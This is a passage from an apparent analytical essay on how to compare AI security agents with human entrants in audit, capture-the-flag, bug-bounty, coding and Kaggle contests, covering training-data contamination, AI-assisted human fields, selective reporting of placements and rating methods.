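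*PentestEval* (2025), a test of AI systems on simulated break-ins, compares tasks based on flaws disclosed before each model's cutoff with tasks based on later or undisclosed flaws. It finds that models do not consistently do better on the earlier group. If the later tasks were easier, though, that could hide an effect of memorisation.

These results are a reason not to attribute every high score to contamination. But a test that finds no contamination is weaker evidence when the developer wants the model to appear uncontaminated. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that contamination introduced at either of the training stages it examines can be hidden from detection methods. An evaluator who doubts a developer's account of the training data needs tasks whose answers the model could not have seen.

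### Four ways to keep the answers out

Using tasks newer than the model is the simplest solution, but suitable ones may be scarce. *Code-Augur* (2026) tested a bug-finding agent on software bugs reported after Claude Sonnet 4.6's training cutoff. For DeepSeek V4, a newer model, the public database had no reproducible bugs from entirely after the cutoff, so the researchers relied partly on the similarity between the two models' results. That similarity is some reassurance, but it would not reveal contamination that affected both models. New tasks also need to be replaced when a model with a later training cutoff is released.

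*JavaVulBench* (2026) offers a practical compromise for larger collections. For each model, it labels test cases published before the model's cutoff as risky and those published after it as clean, and it recommends reporting scores on both the full set and the clean part. A contest evaluator could do the same with old and new contests. A large difference between the two scores would be a sign of possible memorisation but would not measure it, because newer contests may also be harder.

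With private code, evaluators don't need to rely on dates to rule out contamination. PentesterLab (2026) describes how Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted approaches on a flaw that had no public advisory, patch or write-up. One autonomous tool worked for almost 12 hours and missed it. Memory could not have affected that result, but the test covered only one flaw, which has since become public.

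Private code also has no contestants, so an evaluator would have to recruit and pay people, which gives up the main attraction of contest records. Outsiders cannot check the answer key, and sending the code to a commercial model gives the model's developer a copy unless the contract or the technical set-up prevents it.

*VEX-Bench* (2026) uses public code but keeps the answers private. Models must judge whether a known flaw in a software component actually puts the program using it at risk. A manual check of the public discussions behind the tasks found three that considered this question and none that contained the benchmark's answers. A second check, in which models tried to complete passages from those discussions, found no meaningful sign of memorisation. The answers could be kept private because the expert labels were new. Answers to Code4rena audit contests are already public, so an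 evaluator cannot make them private again.

Evaluators can also rewrite the code so that a model cannot recognise it by its text. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 hacking puzzles. They changed names, inserted useless code or disguised the program with obfuscation software, but the same solution worked on every version. Thirteen model configurations then attempted each version five times.

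Renaming everything barely affected the success rate. Adding loops, conditions, functions or comments one kind at a time usually left it above 80%. Adding all four reduced it to 64%, or 56% with renaming. The obfuscation software reduced it to between 23% and 29%.

Memorisation probably explains little of these drops. A model that relied on recognising familiar names should have struggled when only the names changed. The agents instead struggled when the code became harder to read, and they made many more tool calls on the versions with combined changes. Leading models could already solve the original puzzles, so the study provides little evidence about memorisation on problems that models would otherwise fail.

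Rewriting is an even less certain remedy for audit contests. A model that has memorized the idea behind a flaw, rather than the wording of the code, can still recognize the flaw in the rewritten version. The human entrants also worked on the original code, with its helpful names and comments, so their results may not apply to the rewritten version. An evaluator can estimate the added difficulty by rewriting some tasks that are newer than the model. If rewriting lowers scores by 10 points on the new tasks and 20 on the old ones, about half of the drop on the old tasks might come from the model no longer being able to use memorized answers.

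The last option is to enter the agent in a live contest, where no answer key exists yet and human judges can credit flaws that nobody expected. Code-Augur's agent had a similar test outside a contest when it found previously unknown bugs, which the researchers reported to the developers. Finding those bugs shows real ability, but ranking the agent against people would require people to search the same code for the same amount of time.

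Live entry still leaves some problems open. The contest code may reuse parts of older projects whose flaws appear in the models' training data, although human experts would know about some of those flaws too. Each contest also gives only one result against one field of entrants. Since early 2026, many of the human entrants have been using AI themselves.

### When the human entrants began using AI

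Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, dates the start of AI-driven submission volume to February 2026. The timeline in *Navigating the AI Wave*, updated in November, labels January the "human-only submission era". Lee reports that submissions more than doubled within months. The third quarter of 2026 was the busiest on record, up 130% on a year earlier and 22% on the second quarter.

The earlier period was not strictly human-only. HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* reports that nearly 70% of researchers were already using AI tools. XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard that same year. In May 2025, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, began asking every reporter whether AI had helped to find the problem or write the report. Their announcement, reproduced by Willison (2025), adds that the project had not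 yet received a valid security report made with AI help.

February 2026 therefore seems to mark a jump in the number of reports, and perhaps in what the tools could do, rather than the first use of AI. Some projects had trouble handling the volume slightly earlier. The server software project Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January and decided it could not keep up, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Low-quality reports had been increasing for years.

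The best figures on individual reports come from Wordfence, a WordPress security company that pays for reports of flaws in add-ons. According to its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports whose authors said they had used AI rose from 16% in the first full week of tracking to about 66% in spring 2026. Submissions had grown by 453% since October 2025.

Together, those numbers suggest that AI was not the only cause of the increase, or that some people did not admit using it. For every 100 reports in October there were about 553 by spring, and 34% of those, or about 188, declared no AI use. That is nearly double the October number, even if none of the October reports involved AI. Wordfence pays the same whether or not a researcher used AI and sees no incentive to misreport, but a researcher might worry that reviewers will take an AI-assisted report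 less seriously.

*The Mythos moment, accelerating exploits, CVE Program under pressure*, from YesWeHack, another bounty platform, similarly reports that 91% of its surveyed hunters use AI tools in their workflow. In such a survey, "using AI" can mean anything from tidying up a report to running an agent overnight, and these would affect a baseline very differently.

More reports do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Elastic, a software company that used to receive 600 to 850 bounty reports a year, saw a sharp rise in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as informative or not applicable. Lee adds that several researchers often run AI scanners on the same open-source code, which produces more duplicate reports.

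Platforms responded by restricting who could enter. Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring people to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme. On 19 February, Node.js had already stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers without a track record. Identity checks improve a baseline by making it harder for one person to appear as several, but they don't reveal which tools entrants used. Restrictions on newcomers also change the reference population, so comparing 2025 entrants with 2026 entrants partly compares different groups of people.

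### Agents on the leading teams

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, runs an annual capture-the-flag contest for corporate security teams. In 2026, it let teams register separate accounts for AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts across 54 teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 (68%) had at least one, compared with 16 (21%) of the next 75.

This does not show that agents put those teams at the top, because strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so some of the 17 leading teams may have registered an agent and never used it.

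The count could also be too low. If a team member asked a chatbot for help and then submitted the solution from a personal account, it would be recorded as a human solve. The share of points earned by agent accounts may therefore understate the share that depended on AI, and removing those accounts from the leaderboard might not remove all the AI-assisted results.

The contest's results improved over the same period. Two teams solved every puzzle in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. In 2024, the median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start. This fell to 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 in 2026. Hack The Box considers AI a leading cause of the faster solves, along with better preparation and reusable tools, but it cautions that the puzzles and the competitors also changed.

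About 80% of the fall in the median came between the 2024 and 2025 contests, before the surge that HackerOne dates to February 2026, so either AI was already helping a great deal by 2025 or much of the improvement had other causes. The contest made no controlled comparison of teams with and without AI, which Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest had attempted in 2025.

### How an AI-assisted field changes a placement

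When human entrants use AI tools, an agent can place lower even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose the skill of unaided entrants follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an agent has a skill of 1. The agent beats 84% of them. Suppose a tool then adds 0.8 to a person's skill, which multiplies their odds of finding a given flaw by about 2.2. If everyone uses the tool, the same agent beats only 58% of the field. If half of them use it, the agent beats 71%.

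An evaluator who does not know how many entrants used AI can place this agent anywhere from the 58th to the 84th percentile. In practice the range could be wider, because the evaluator also does not know how much AI helped those entrants, and the benefit probably differs from person to person.

In an extreme case, the entrants use the same model that the evaluator is testing. If everyone submits all of the model's findings and some add their own, the model would come last or tie for last on recall, even if it could beat each of those people working without it. The contest would then measure what people add to the model, which is useful to know but is not a human baseline.

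Shared tools also make entrants more alike. Sprague (2026) argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who use the same leading models will have the same blind spots. HackerOne has an interest in this argument because it depends on human hunters, but the argument fits Lee's observation about duplicates. Under Code4rena's prize formula, flaws that the shared tool finds would be worth almost nothing, and the ranking would depend on the few that it misses.

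Shared tools also distort estimates of undiscovered flaws. Capture–recapture methods treat overlap between searchers as a sign that few flaws remain. If 50 people run the same tool, their reports will overlap heavily even if the code contains many flaws the tool cannot find. The estimated total will then be too low, and everyone's recall will look too high.

### The trade-off in choosing a cut-off date

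Older contests are more likely to have human entrants who worked without AI, but their answers are also more likely to be in a model's training data. For a while, some contests avoided both problems reasonably well. The table uses Anthropic's published cutoffs and takes HackerOne's date as the end of the mostly human period.

| Model | Training data ends | Full months left before February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
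| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | None |

For Opus 4.6, contests from September 2025 to January 2026 at least roughly satisfy both conditions. For Fable 5.1, every contest the model cannot have seen took place at least four months after the shift. Code4rena had also announced its closure by then, so almost its entire archive predates that model's cutoff.

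The February date is lenient about AI use by human contestants. If nearly 70% of HackerOne's researchers used AI tools in 2025, a strict evaluator would prefer contests from before chatbots became popular at the end of 2022. Code4rena has less than two years of records from before then, and all current models could have seen the answers. A less strict evaluator might accept 2025 contests because the tools were weaker then, but would have to describe the baseline as people with 2025 AI tools.

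No choice of contest date solves this for current models, so the evaluator has to decide which error matters less. Old contests probably overstate what the AI can do compared with unaided people, while new ones probably understate it because the human contestants have AI help. If an agent ranks near the top in both, that is fairly strong evidence of its ability, since the two errors push in opposite directions. If it ranks high in old contests and low in new ones, contamination and a stronger human field are both plausible explanations, and the evaluator cannot tell which is responsible from the placements alone.

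### What old baselines are still good for

Contamination usually raises scores, so a poor result on an old contest is easier to trust than a good one. If a model may have read the answers and still misses a flaw, it probably would have missed it without reading them. The three 2024 tasks with an average detection rate of 4% are therefore evidence of weaknesses in early-2026 agents. An agent can also score badly because it refuses to work or runs out of time, so evaluators should rule out those causes first.

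Old contest records are also still evidence of how people performed, even if models have since been trained on them. They show how much results varied between entrants, how often the same person did well in different contests, and which flaws most people missed. Researchers can use them to estimate how hard flaws are for unaided people to find, then look for similar flaws in code that no model has been trained on. Because similarity is difficult to judge, this would give only a rough estimate of the human score on the new code and would not replace testing people on it.

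A fixed historical baseline is also useful for some questions about progress. "As good as a strong auditor in 2022" means the same thing every year, while "as good as the current field" becomes harder to achieve as the field's tools improve. The historical baseline is more relevant to what AI adds to a person who would otherwise work alone, and the current one is more relevant to whether an AI could compete today.

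Older models could provide less contaminated data points for such a comparison. Claude Opus 3's training data ended two months before the zkSync Era contest of October 2023, so an evaluator with access to the model could test it on that code without the contest results being in its training data. Evaluators could do the same with later models and later contests up to the start of 2026. The results would show how AI compared with a mostly human field over more than two years, but they would stop just before the models evaluators now most want to measure.

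## How AI systems have placed in live security contests

An AI agent in a live contest cannot rely on published answers, which seems to lower its score. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran the same six agents on old capture-the-flag puzzles and in five live contests in 2025. The agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones, although differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. However, most reports of live placements come from people who built the agent, and few make clear how much those people helped it.

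### Savant Chat and LucidScan in audit contests

According to a paid press release, the AI auditing tool Savant Chat came sixth in a Sherlock contest in 2025. An entrant can rank high at Sherlock and still miss most of the flaws, as the Zealynx intern did in placing eighth. Interpreting Savant Chat's rank would require Sherlock's own results, including how many entrants had a valid finding and how many people shared each of the tool's findings, as well as information on who chose and edited the reports. Without these, the placement supports little more than the claim that the tool, perhaps with its developers' help, found some real flaws.

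The contest described in *Shuttle* is much better documented. The Shuttle system automatically revises the workflow of an AI scanner called LucidScan. It started from a simple three-step workflow and improved it over eight rounds, using ten training projects. The researchers then entered the scanner in the November 2026 contest, against a field of 896 submitting researchers.

| Severity | Found by LucidScan | Confirmed in the contest | Recall | Rank by recall |
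|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 8 | 75% | tied 1st |
| Medium | 28 | 64 | 44% | tied 2nd |
| High and Medium together | 34 | 72 | 47% | 2nd |
| Low | 24 | 151 | 16% | 3rd |
| Informational | 16 | 229 | 7% | tied 6th |

The judges accepted 78 of the AI system's 84 reports (93%), and it finished third overall. None of the 896 individual entrants found more than six of the eight High flaws, and only one found more than 34 of the 72 High and Medium flaws.

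LucidScan's third place earned $1,136, or 2.3% of the $50,000 prize pool, for a score of 7.24 points. The paper does not name the platform, so the prize formula is unknown. Under Sherlock's formula, LucidScan's six Highs and 28 Mediums would be worth 58 points if nobody else had found them. If the contest used a similar formula, many other people also found most of what LucidScan found, and a contestant who was the only one to find two Highs (10 points) would have overtaken it. The result is therefore better evidence of wide coverage than of an ability to find what others miss.

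It is unclear how much people helped. Before submission, the findings were checked against the contest's scope, stripped of duplicates and verified with working demonstrations. The paper treats these steps as outside its subject and does not specify whether people or software carried them out. The 93% validity rate reflects the whole process, so the scanner's own rate may be much lower. The recall figures are less affected because filtering can only remove findings, unless someone noticed a new flaw while checking an old one.

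Three of the paper's eight authors work for CertiK, a company that sells smart-contract audits. The paper also doesn't name the project, so outsiders can't check the leaderboard, read the rejected reports or confirm that no person wrote any of the account's submissions. If the paper is accurate, third place is a strong result against current contestants. Many of them probably used AI too, so the result doesn't show how the scanner compares with auditors working without AI.

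### How much one result can vary

The contest's 72 serious flaws are a sample of the flaws that LucidScan might be asked to find. A Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying success rate when the sample is small. For x successes in n trials, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The scanner found six of the eight accepted High flaws in this contest, which gives an interval of about 41% to 93% for its detection rate. It found 34 of the 72 accepted High and Medium flaws, which gives an interval of about 36% to 59%. The intervals describe how the scanner might do on other flaws of the same kind, since the counts for this contest are known exactly.

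Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that each flaw is an independent trial. Flaws in one codebase often sit in the same component or follow from the same mistaken assumption. A scanner may find all of them once it works out how the component behaves, or none if it doesn't review that component. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If the 72 flaws came in groups of six with a correlation of 0.2, they would carry as much information as 36 independent flaws, and the interval for 47% would widen to 32–63%.

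A different codebase could change the result even more. *Shuttle* also tested the scanner on 13 projects not used for training, and recall averaged 70% but ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of these projects had only one or two serious flaws, but recall still ranged from 49% to 86% on the four with more than ten. Recall may have been lower in the live contest partly because a large crowd of contestants adds obscure flaws to the answer key that a smaller one would have missed. The contest had 72 known serious flaws, while the 13 projects averaged about nine.

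Rank can change more easily than recall because it also depends on how close the competitors' scores are. In *STRIATUM-CTF*, Hugglestone, Jacob Chacko and colleagues (2026) describe entering an agent in a four-hour contest at Florida State University in November 2025. More than 30 teams registered and 22 solved at least one puzzle. Most of the competitors were students who had taken the university's course on offensive security. The agent came first with 215 points. The next two teams scored 205 and 200, and everyone else scored below 135.

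The researchers are in the university's computer science department and have links to the course, but they did not write the puzzles. They present the win as a sign of feasibility, not of superiority over human experts. In a separate test, they gave the agent three attempts at each of 15 puzzles under identical conditions. It solved five of the puzzles on some attempts but not on others. About every ten minutes, an operator told the agent to continue but gave no hints.

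Variation of this size could easily have changed the result of the live contest, where the agent solved 26 puzzles worth an average of 8.3 points. If five of those were puzzles that it solves two-thirds of the time each, it would miss at least two of them in 54% of reruns. Missing two would drop it from first to third, unless it solved others that it had missed the first time.

### CAI's results in 2025

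CAI, the agent that did best in Palisade's two contests, has the most extensive set of placements. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report its results in those contests and three others. They work for Alias Robotics, the start-up that makes CAI and sells access to the language model it mainly runs on. They conclude that puzzle contests of this kind are now "a solved game" for well-engineered agents.

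| Contest | Field | Highest rank reached | Final rank | Final position in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 teams | 6 | 21 | top 13% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 22 | 859 | top 11% |
| Dragos OT (industrial systems) | over 1,200 teams | 1 | 6 | top 0.5% |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 14 | 21 | top 3% |
| NeuroGrid | 155 AI teams | 1 | 1 | top 0.6% |

CAI's only first place at the end of a contest was in NeuroGrid, where its leaderboard contained no human-only teams. Its best final rank against people was sixth. But the paper's summary emphasises the highest rank CAI reached at any point, including a temporary first place in the Dragos contest. Reporting the highest rank favours teams that start fast, while human teams in a two-day event have to sleep and have no reason to rush for an early lead.

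The final ranks, by contrast, understate the agent's ability because the company stopped it early in several contests. In Cyber Apocalypse, it reached 22nd place during its three-hour run, then fell to 859th as other teams kept working. A full run would probably have ended between those ranks.

The early stop probably mattered less in the Dragos contest. CAI had solved 32 of 34 puzzles and stopped making progress after about 20 hours, before the company paused it at 24. It finished sixth, exactly 1,000 points behind the three human teams that shared the top score. CAI missed two puzzles, one of which no team solved. The other was worth 1,000 points, so solving it would apparently have tied CAI for the top score.

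The paper also reports that CAI scored its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the five best human teams did on average. One of those teams was much slower than the rest, which pulled down the average. CAI was 3%, or about ten minutes, faster than the fastest human team.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that CAI could have reached the maximum score in Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest, in about 80 hours. The leaders took 31 to 54 days, but that is calendar time, not hours of work. The estimate also assumes that CAI would have kept up its pace, but it solved 44 puzzles in the first 8.5 hours and only 14 in the remaining 15 or so, presumably because the harder ones were left.

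The extent of human involvement is again unclear. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe CAI as autonomous but also mention people "teleoperating" it, and they do not count how often those people intervened. The results are good evidence that by late 2025 an agent and its operators could finish near the top of large open contests, but they do not show how the agent would have done alone.

### NeuroGrid

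In November 2025, Hack The Box gave human-only teams and teams running AI agents 72 hours to solve the same 36 challenges. Its *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives the results.

| | Human-only teams | AI-agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 |
| Attempted a challenge | 958 | 120 |
| Solved at least one | 441 | 87 |
| Challenges solved by the best team | 36 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

Hack The Box's headline result is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. It divided the AI solve rate by the human one for each challenge and averaged the 36 ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved. For example, if 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another, the ratios are 1.2 and 5. Their average is 3.1, but the AI teams solved only 27% more challenges per team.

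Hack The Box also reports that, among teams with at least one solve, AI teams completed 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Including teams that tried but solved nothing raises the ratio to roughly 2.7. The AI advantage can therefore be 1.7, 2.7 or 3.2, depending on which teams the analyst includes and how the results are averaged.

Among the top 5% of teams, the reported advantage was 1.69. That group contains about 48 human teams but only six AI teams, so one unusually good or bad AI team could noticeably change that figure. Comparing only the best human team with the best AI team favors the humans, because the best of 958 teams will usually beat the best of 120 even if the two groups are equally skilled. The human team's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of human superiority than it seems.

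Teams chose which side of NeuroGrid to join, although Hack The Box calls it the largest controlled comparison of its kind. The AI side's prizes could attract specialist developers, and the human side may have attracted more casual players. The organiser does not explain how it kept AI out of the human-only teams. It also has a commercial interest, since its main recommendation to companies is to train staff to work with AI.

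The AI teams also had human oversight, according to Hack The Box, and the fifth-placed entrant's account shows what that could involve. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) reports capturing 38 of 45 flags (the puzzles' secret strings) "without any manual intervention", but also describes a human-in-the-loop phase that produced five solves. 0ca also encouraged agents to try new approaches when they gave up. Even a conscientious entrant may disagree with an evaluator about what counts as supervision and what counts as help.

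CAI won the AI side with 41 of 45 flags. This is consistent with the best AI team's 32 of 36 challenges, because some challenges had several flags, including one with five. CAI's four missing flags could have belonged to between one and four challenges, so it completed between 32 and 35, and exactly 32 if each missing flag came from a different challenge. This fits 0ca's report that no AI team solved three of the challenges, which would account for three of CAI's four missing flags. The top human team solved all three.

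The twentyfold speed advantage over people claimed for CAI comes from comparing a well-funded AI agent with a cheaper one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes, while human teams needed more than 24 hours. Elsewhere in their paper, they identify the competitor that needed 24 hours as 0ca, whose entry was also an AI system. By 0ca's account, 0ca began with a free model to save money and turned to one of the most effective agents only on the last day.

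### Agents against students and finalists

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested autonomous agents on the puzzles from a 24-hour contest at a university. The contest had 95 participants and 17 new puzzles worth 7,700 points in total. The researchers, from William & Mary and IBM, hosted it and ran the agents in parallel on a separate scoreboard. Unlike in most audit contests, adding an agent would not have changed anyone else's score, because each puzzle was worth a fixed number of points.

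The test paired each of four agent designs with three Claude models, making 12 combinations. The best combination scored 4,900 points, equal to second place, after running for about four hours at a cost of just under $100. Two others would have come third and fifth, and the weakest scored 300. The best solved 12 of the 17 puzzles, while the median combination solved only three or four. Second place was the best of 12 results, so someone choosing an agent before the contest might have picked a much worse one.

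Each agent had up to three attempts at a puzzle, with a larger budget each time. This is not obviously unfair, since a human team can also return to a puzzle after failing, but the agents might have scored lower with a single attempt.

The human field was inexperienced. Of the 41 participants who joined the study, 17 had never entered such a contest and only three rated themselves highly enough to count as experts. The participants could also use an assistant running the same Claude models as the agents. The placement is therefore partly a comparison between an agent that directs itself and students prompting the same model, often by pasting in the whole puzzle and asking for a solution. It is good evidence that a well-designed agent could get more out of those models than most of the students could, but it does not establish how the agent would compare with professionals.

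A little human help would have moved the best agent into first place. Its developers went back to the five puzzles it had failed and solved two of them with it, which raised its score to 5,700. On one puzzle, a person broke the agent out of a repetitive loop, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested that it look more widely through the code. The agent did most of the work, but it had spent its whole budget and failed without those three interventions. Saying only that people "supervised" an agent therefore leaves unclear how much they contributed to its result.

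A more selective contest produced a lower placing in July 2026, when an AI system came 18th in the general division of the final of Codegate, an international hacking contest in Seoul (유, 2026). *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* calls the result disappointing, describes the system as still behind human strategy and judgment on complex problems, and concludes in its headline that AI has yet to surpass people. But finalists are usually much stronger than an open field, so 18th place there could reflect more skill than first place among students. How much skill it reflects also depends on whether there were 20 finalists or 50.

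Some widely publicised placements involve no human opponents. Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA (Trail of Bits, 2025). The entrants were automated systems that looked for flaws in open-source software and repaired them. The rules prohibited human interaction, which rules out human help as an explanation for the result. But the systems were ranked only against each other, so an evaluator cannot use the placement as a human baseline.

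### Selective reporting

Announced placements overstate how well AI systems usually do, even if every announcement is true, because companies have much more reason to announce a sixth place than a 600th. Suppose an agent is equally likely to finish anywhere in the field. If it enters ten contests, it has a 65% chance of finishing in the top 10% at least once. Its best result will on average be in the top 9%, so anyone who hears only about that result will mistake a mediocre agent for a very good one.

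The same thing can happen within a single contest, when a developer reports the best of several agents or the best moment of one agent's run, and in replays of old contests. Pashov, a company that audits smart contracts, ran its AI tool on the code from a past contest with about 100 participants. The tool found 14 of the 17 flaws (82%) in under 20 minutes, while the best human entrant had found eight.

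*Shuttle* includes a test of Pashov's tool on its 13 validation projects, with much more mixed results. With the best of three models, the tool's average recall was 44%. It found every serious flaw in three of the projects and none in three others, so a company that wrote about only one project could have reported either 100% or 0%. This test also has weaknesses. Shuttle's developers were comparing a rival product with their own, ran it only once on each project with default settings, and may have used a different version from the one in Pashov's example.

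A study that reports every entry gives a better idea of typical performance. Lee and colleagues combined three language models with two agent designs and reported ranks for all six combinations in three of the five live contests they entered. They connected the agents to each contest through one team account to avoid filling the leaderboard with extra teams, but kept each agent's progress separate.

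| Contest | Teams | Teams with at least one solve | Ranks of the six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CubeCTF | 1,059 | 375 | 90, 163, 180, 180, two unranked |
| UIUCTF | 985 | 642 | 335, 462, 462, 535, 535, 642 |
| SekaiCTF | 2,239 | 1,054 | 651, five unranked |

The best of these 18 results was 90th out of 1,059 teams. Someone reporting only that result could truthfully say that an AI agent finished in the top 9% of an international hacking contest. But the median result was in the bottom fifth of the teams that solved anything, and seven of the 18 entries did not earn a rank.

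These agents are a poor guide to what the best systems could do, even in 2025. The researchers used models that were no longer the strongest available and made three attempts per puzzle, spending at most about $3 on each attempt. A well-funded developer would have done better, as CAI's results in the same year suggest. But a company with agents as weak as these could still have found one placement worth advertising, and the public would not have learned of the other 17 unless someone published them.

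## What coding, machine-learning and forecasting contests add

Some contests outside security keep better records of their entrants than audit contests do. Codeforces, a website for programming competitions, gives every competitor a rating that carries over from one contest to the next. Kaggle hosts competitions to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset, and its final rankings can include more than a thousand teams. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to AI systems and a group of professionals and reports all the systems' results, which leaves less room for selective reporting. All three score entrants against answers that don't depend on what the entrants found.

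### How a rating links contests

Codeforces rates competitors with a version of the Elo system, best known from chess. If competitors A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

In a programming contest, E is the chance that A finishes ahead of B. Someone rated 1,600 should finish ahead of someone rated 1,400 about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. The curve has the same shape as the one in the latent-skill model for audit contests, with one point of skill equal to about 174 Elo points.

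After each contest, Codeforces raises the ratings of people who did better than expected and lowers those of people who did worse. This puts results from different contests on one scale, if enough people keep competing. Codeforces also rates its problems, so that competitors rated 1,800 have a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1,800 the first time they see it. Audit contests publish no comparable difficulty ratings, since their severity ratings describe the damage a flaw could do.

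*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used this system to give language models ratings comparable with people's. The researchers belong to the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models. They took 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024 and had each model write programs to solve them. A bot then submitted the programs to Codeforces, which avoids a common source of error because the site keeps its test cases secret and about 30% of the problems accept more than one correct output.

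For each contest, the researchers worked out where the model would have ranked among the n human entrants, and then solved for its rating r:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)).

Here m is the model's rank, r_i is the rating of the i-th person, and the sum runs over all n people. The right-hand side is the expected number of people who finish ahead of a competitor rated r.

Suppose 100 entrants are rated 1,200, another 100 are rated 1,600, and a model comes 60th. Its rating is then about 1,595, because a model with that rating would be expected to finish behind about nine of the weaker group and 51 of the stronger group. If all 200 entrants were rated 1,200, the same 60th place would give a rating of only 1,347. An audit contest's leaderboard does not adjust for the strength of the field.

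The equation uses the model's rank as the number of people ahead of it, which overcounts them by one, since someone in 60th place has 59 people ahead. This makes almost no difference with thousands of entrants, but in a field of 26 people with equal ratings, it would rate a model in second place about 130 points too low.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 1,578, ahead of nearly 90% of human participants. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 1,261, at about the 60th percentile, and the other models were in the bottom quarter. These models are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

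Quan and colleagues also found that models often got higher ratings from easier contests, so a single rating does not fully describe a model's ability. They left out the hardest division because most models could not solve even its easiest problems, so the published ratings of the weaker models are probably a little high.

### Time and failed attempts

Codeforces ranks competitors by speed as well as by which problems they solve. Quan and colleagues assumed that models submit within the first minute, so they applied no time penalty. A model therefore ranks ahead of almost everyone who solved the same problems.

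This can change a rating considerably. Suppose 1,000 people, all rated 1,400, enter a contest. Two hundred solve more problems than the model, 300 solve the same problems, and 500 solve fewer. If the model submits instantly and makes no failed attempts, it comes 201st and gets a rating of about 1,640. If it worked at the median speed of the 300 people it tied with, it would come about 351st and get about 1,507. The 133-point difference comes entirely from speed. Counting speed is appropriate if the evaluator wants to know who would win the contest, but misleading if they want to know which problems the model can solve.

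The penalty for failed attempts has the opposite effect. Each model had up to eight attempts per problem and lost points for every failure before a success, as a person would. An evaluator who counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds does not penalize those failures. The researchers note that the limit of eight may have lowered the ratings slightly.

### From Kaggle leaderboards to medals

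Kaggle competitors often work for weeks or months on one problem, which makes them a better comparison for long engineering tasks. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into *MLE-bench*, a test for AI agents. They began with 5,673 completed competitions, removed those run by the community, and manually screened the remaining 586. They estimate that an experienced engineer today could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 in under two hours, excluding model training time, and that 15 would take more than ten hours.

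An agent receives the task description and the data, and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the file with the competition's own measure of accuracy and finds where that score would have ranked on the final leaderboard. The agent then gets a medal under Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze or better | Silver or better | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
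| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

Kaggle varies its medal cut-offs with the size of the field so that a medal reflects a similar achievement, on the assumption that larger fields contain more weak entrants. A bronze medal can mean the top 40% of a field of 200 or the top 10% of a field of 2,000. Chan and colleagues also awarded medals in competitions where Kaggle had given none.

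The agents and the people were often scored on different data. Kaggle often keeps test data private after a competition ends. In those cases, the researchers set aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set. They checked that an example submission scored about the same on both test sets. This makes a large mismatch less likely, but a small one could still move an agent across a medal cut-off where scores are close together. Agents in these competitions also had about 10% less training data than the original entrants.

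The working conditions of agents and people differed more. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. People had far longer, and could often make up to five submissions a day and see how each one scored, while the agents could check only whether their file was in a valid format. But many of the competitions are years old, so the agents could use methods and software that did not exist when the people competed. Nobody has measured whether these differences cancel out.

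### MLE-bench results

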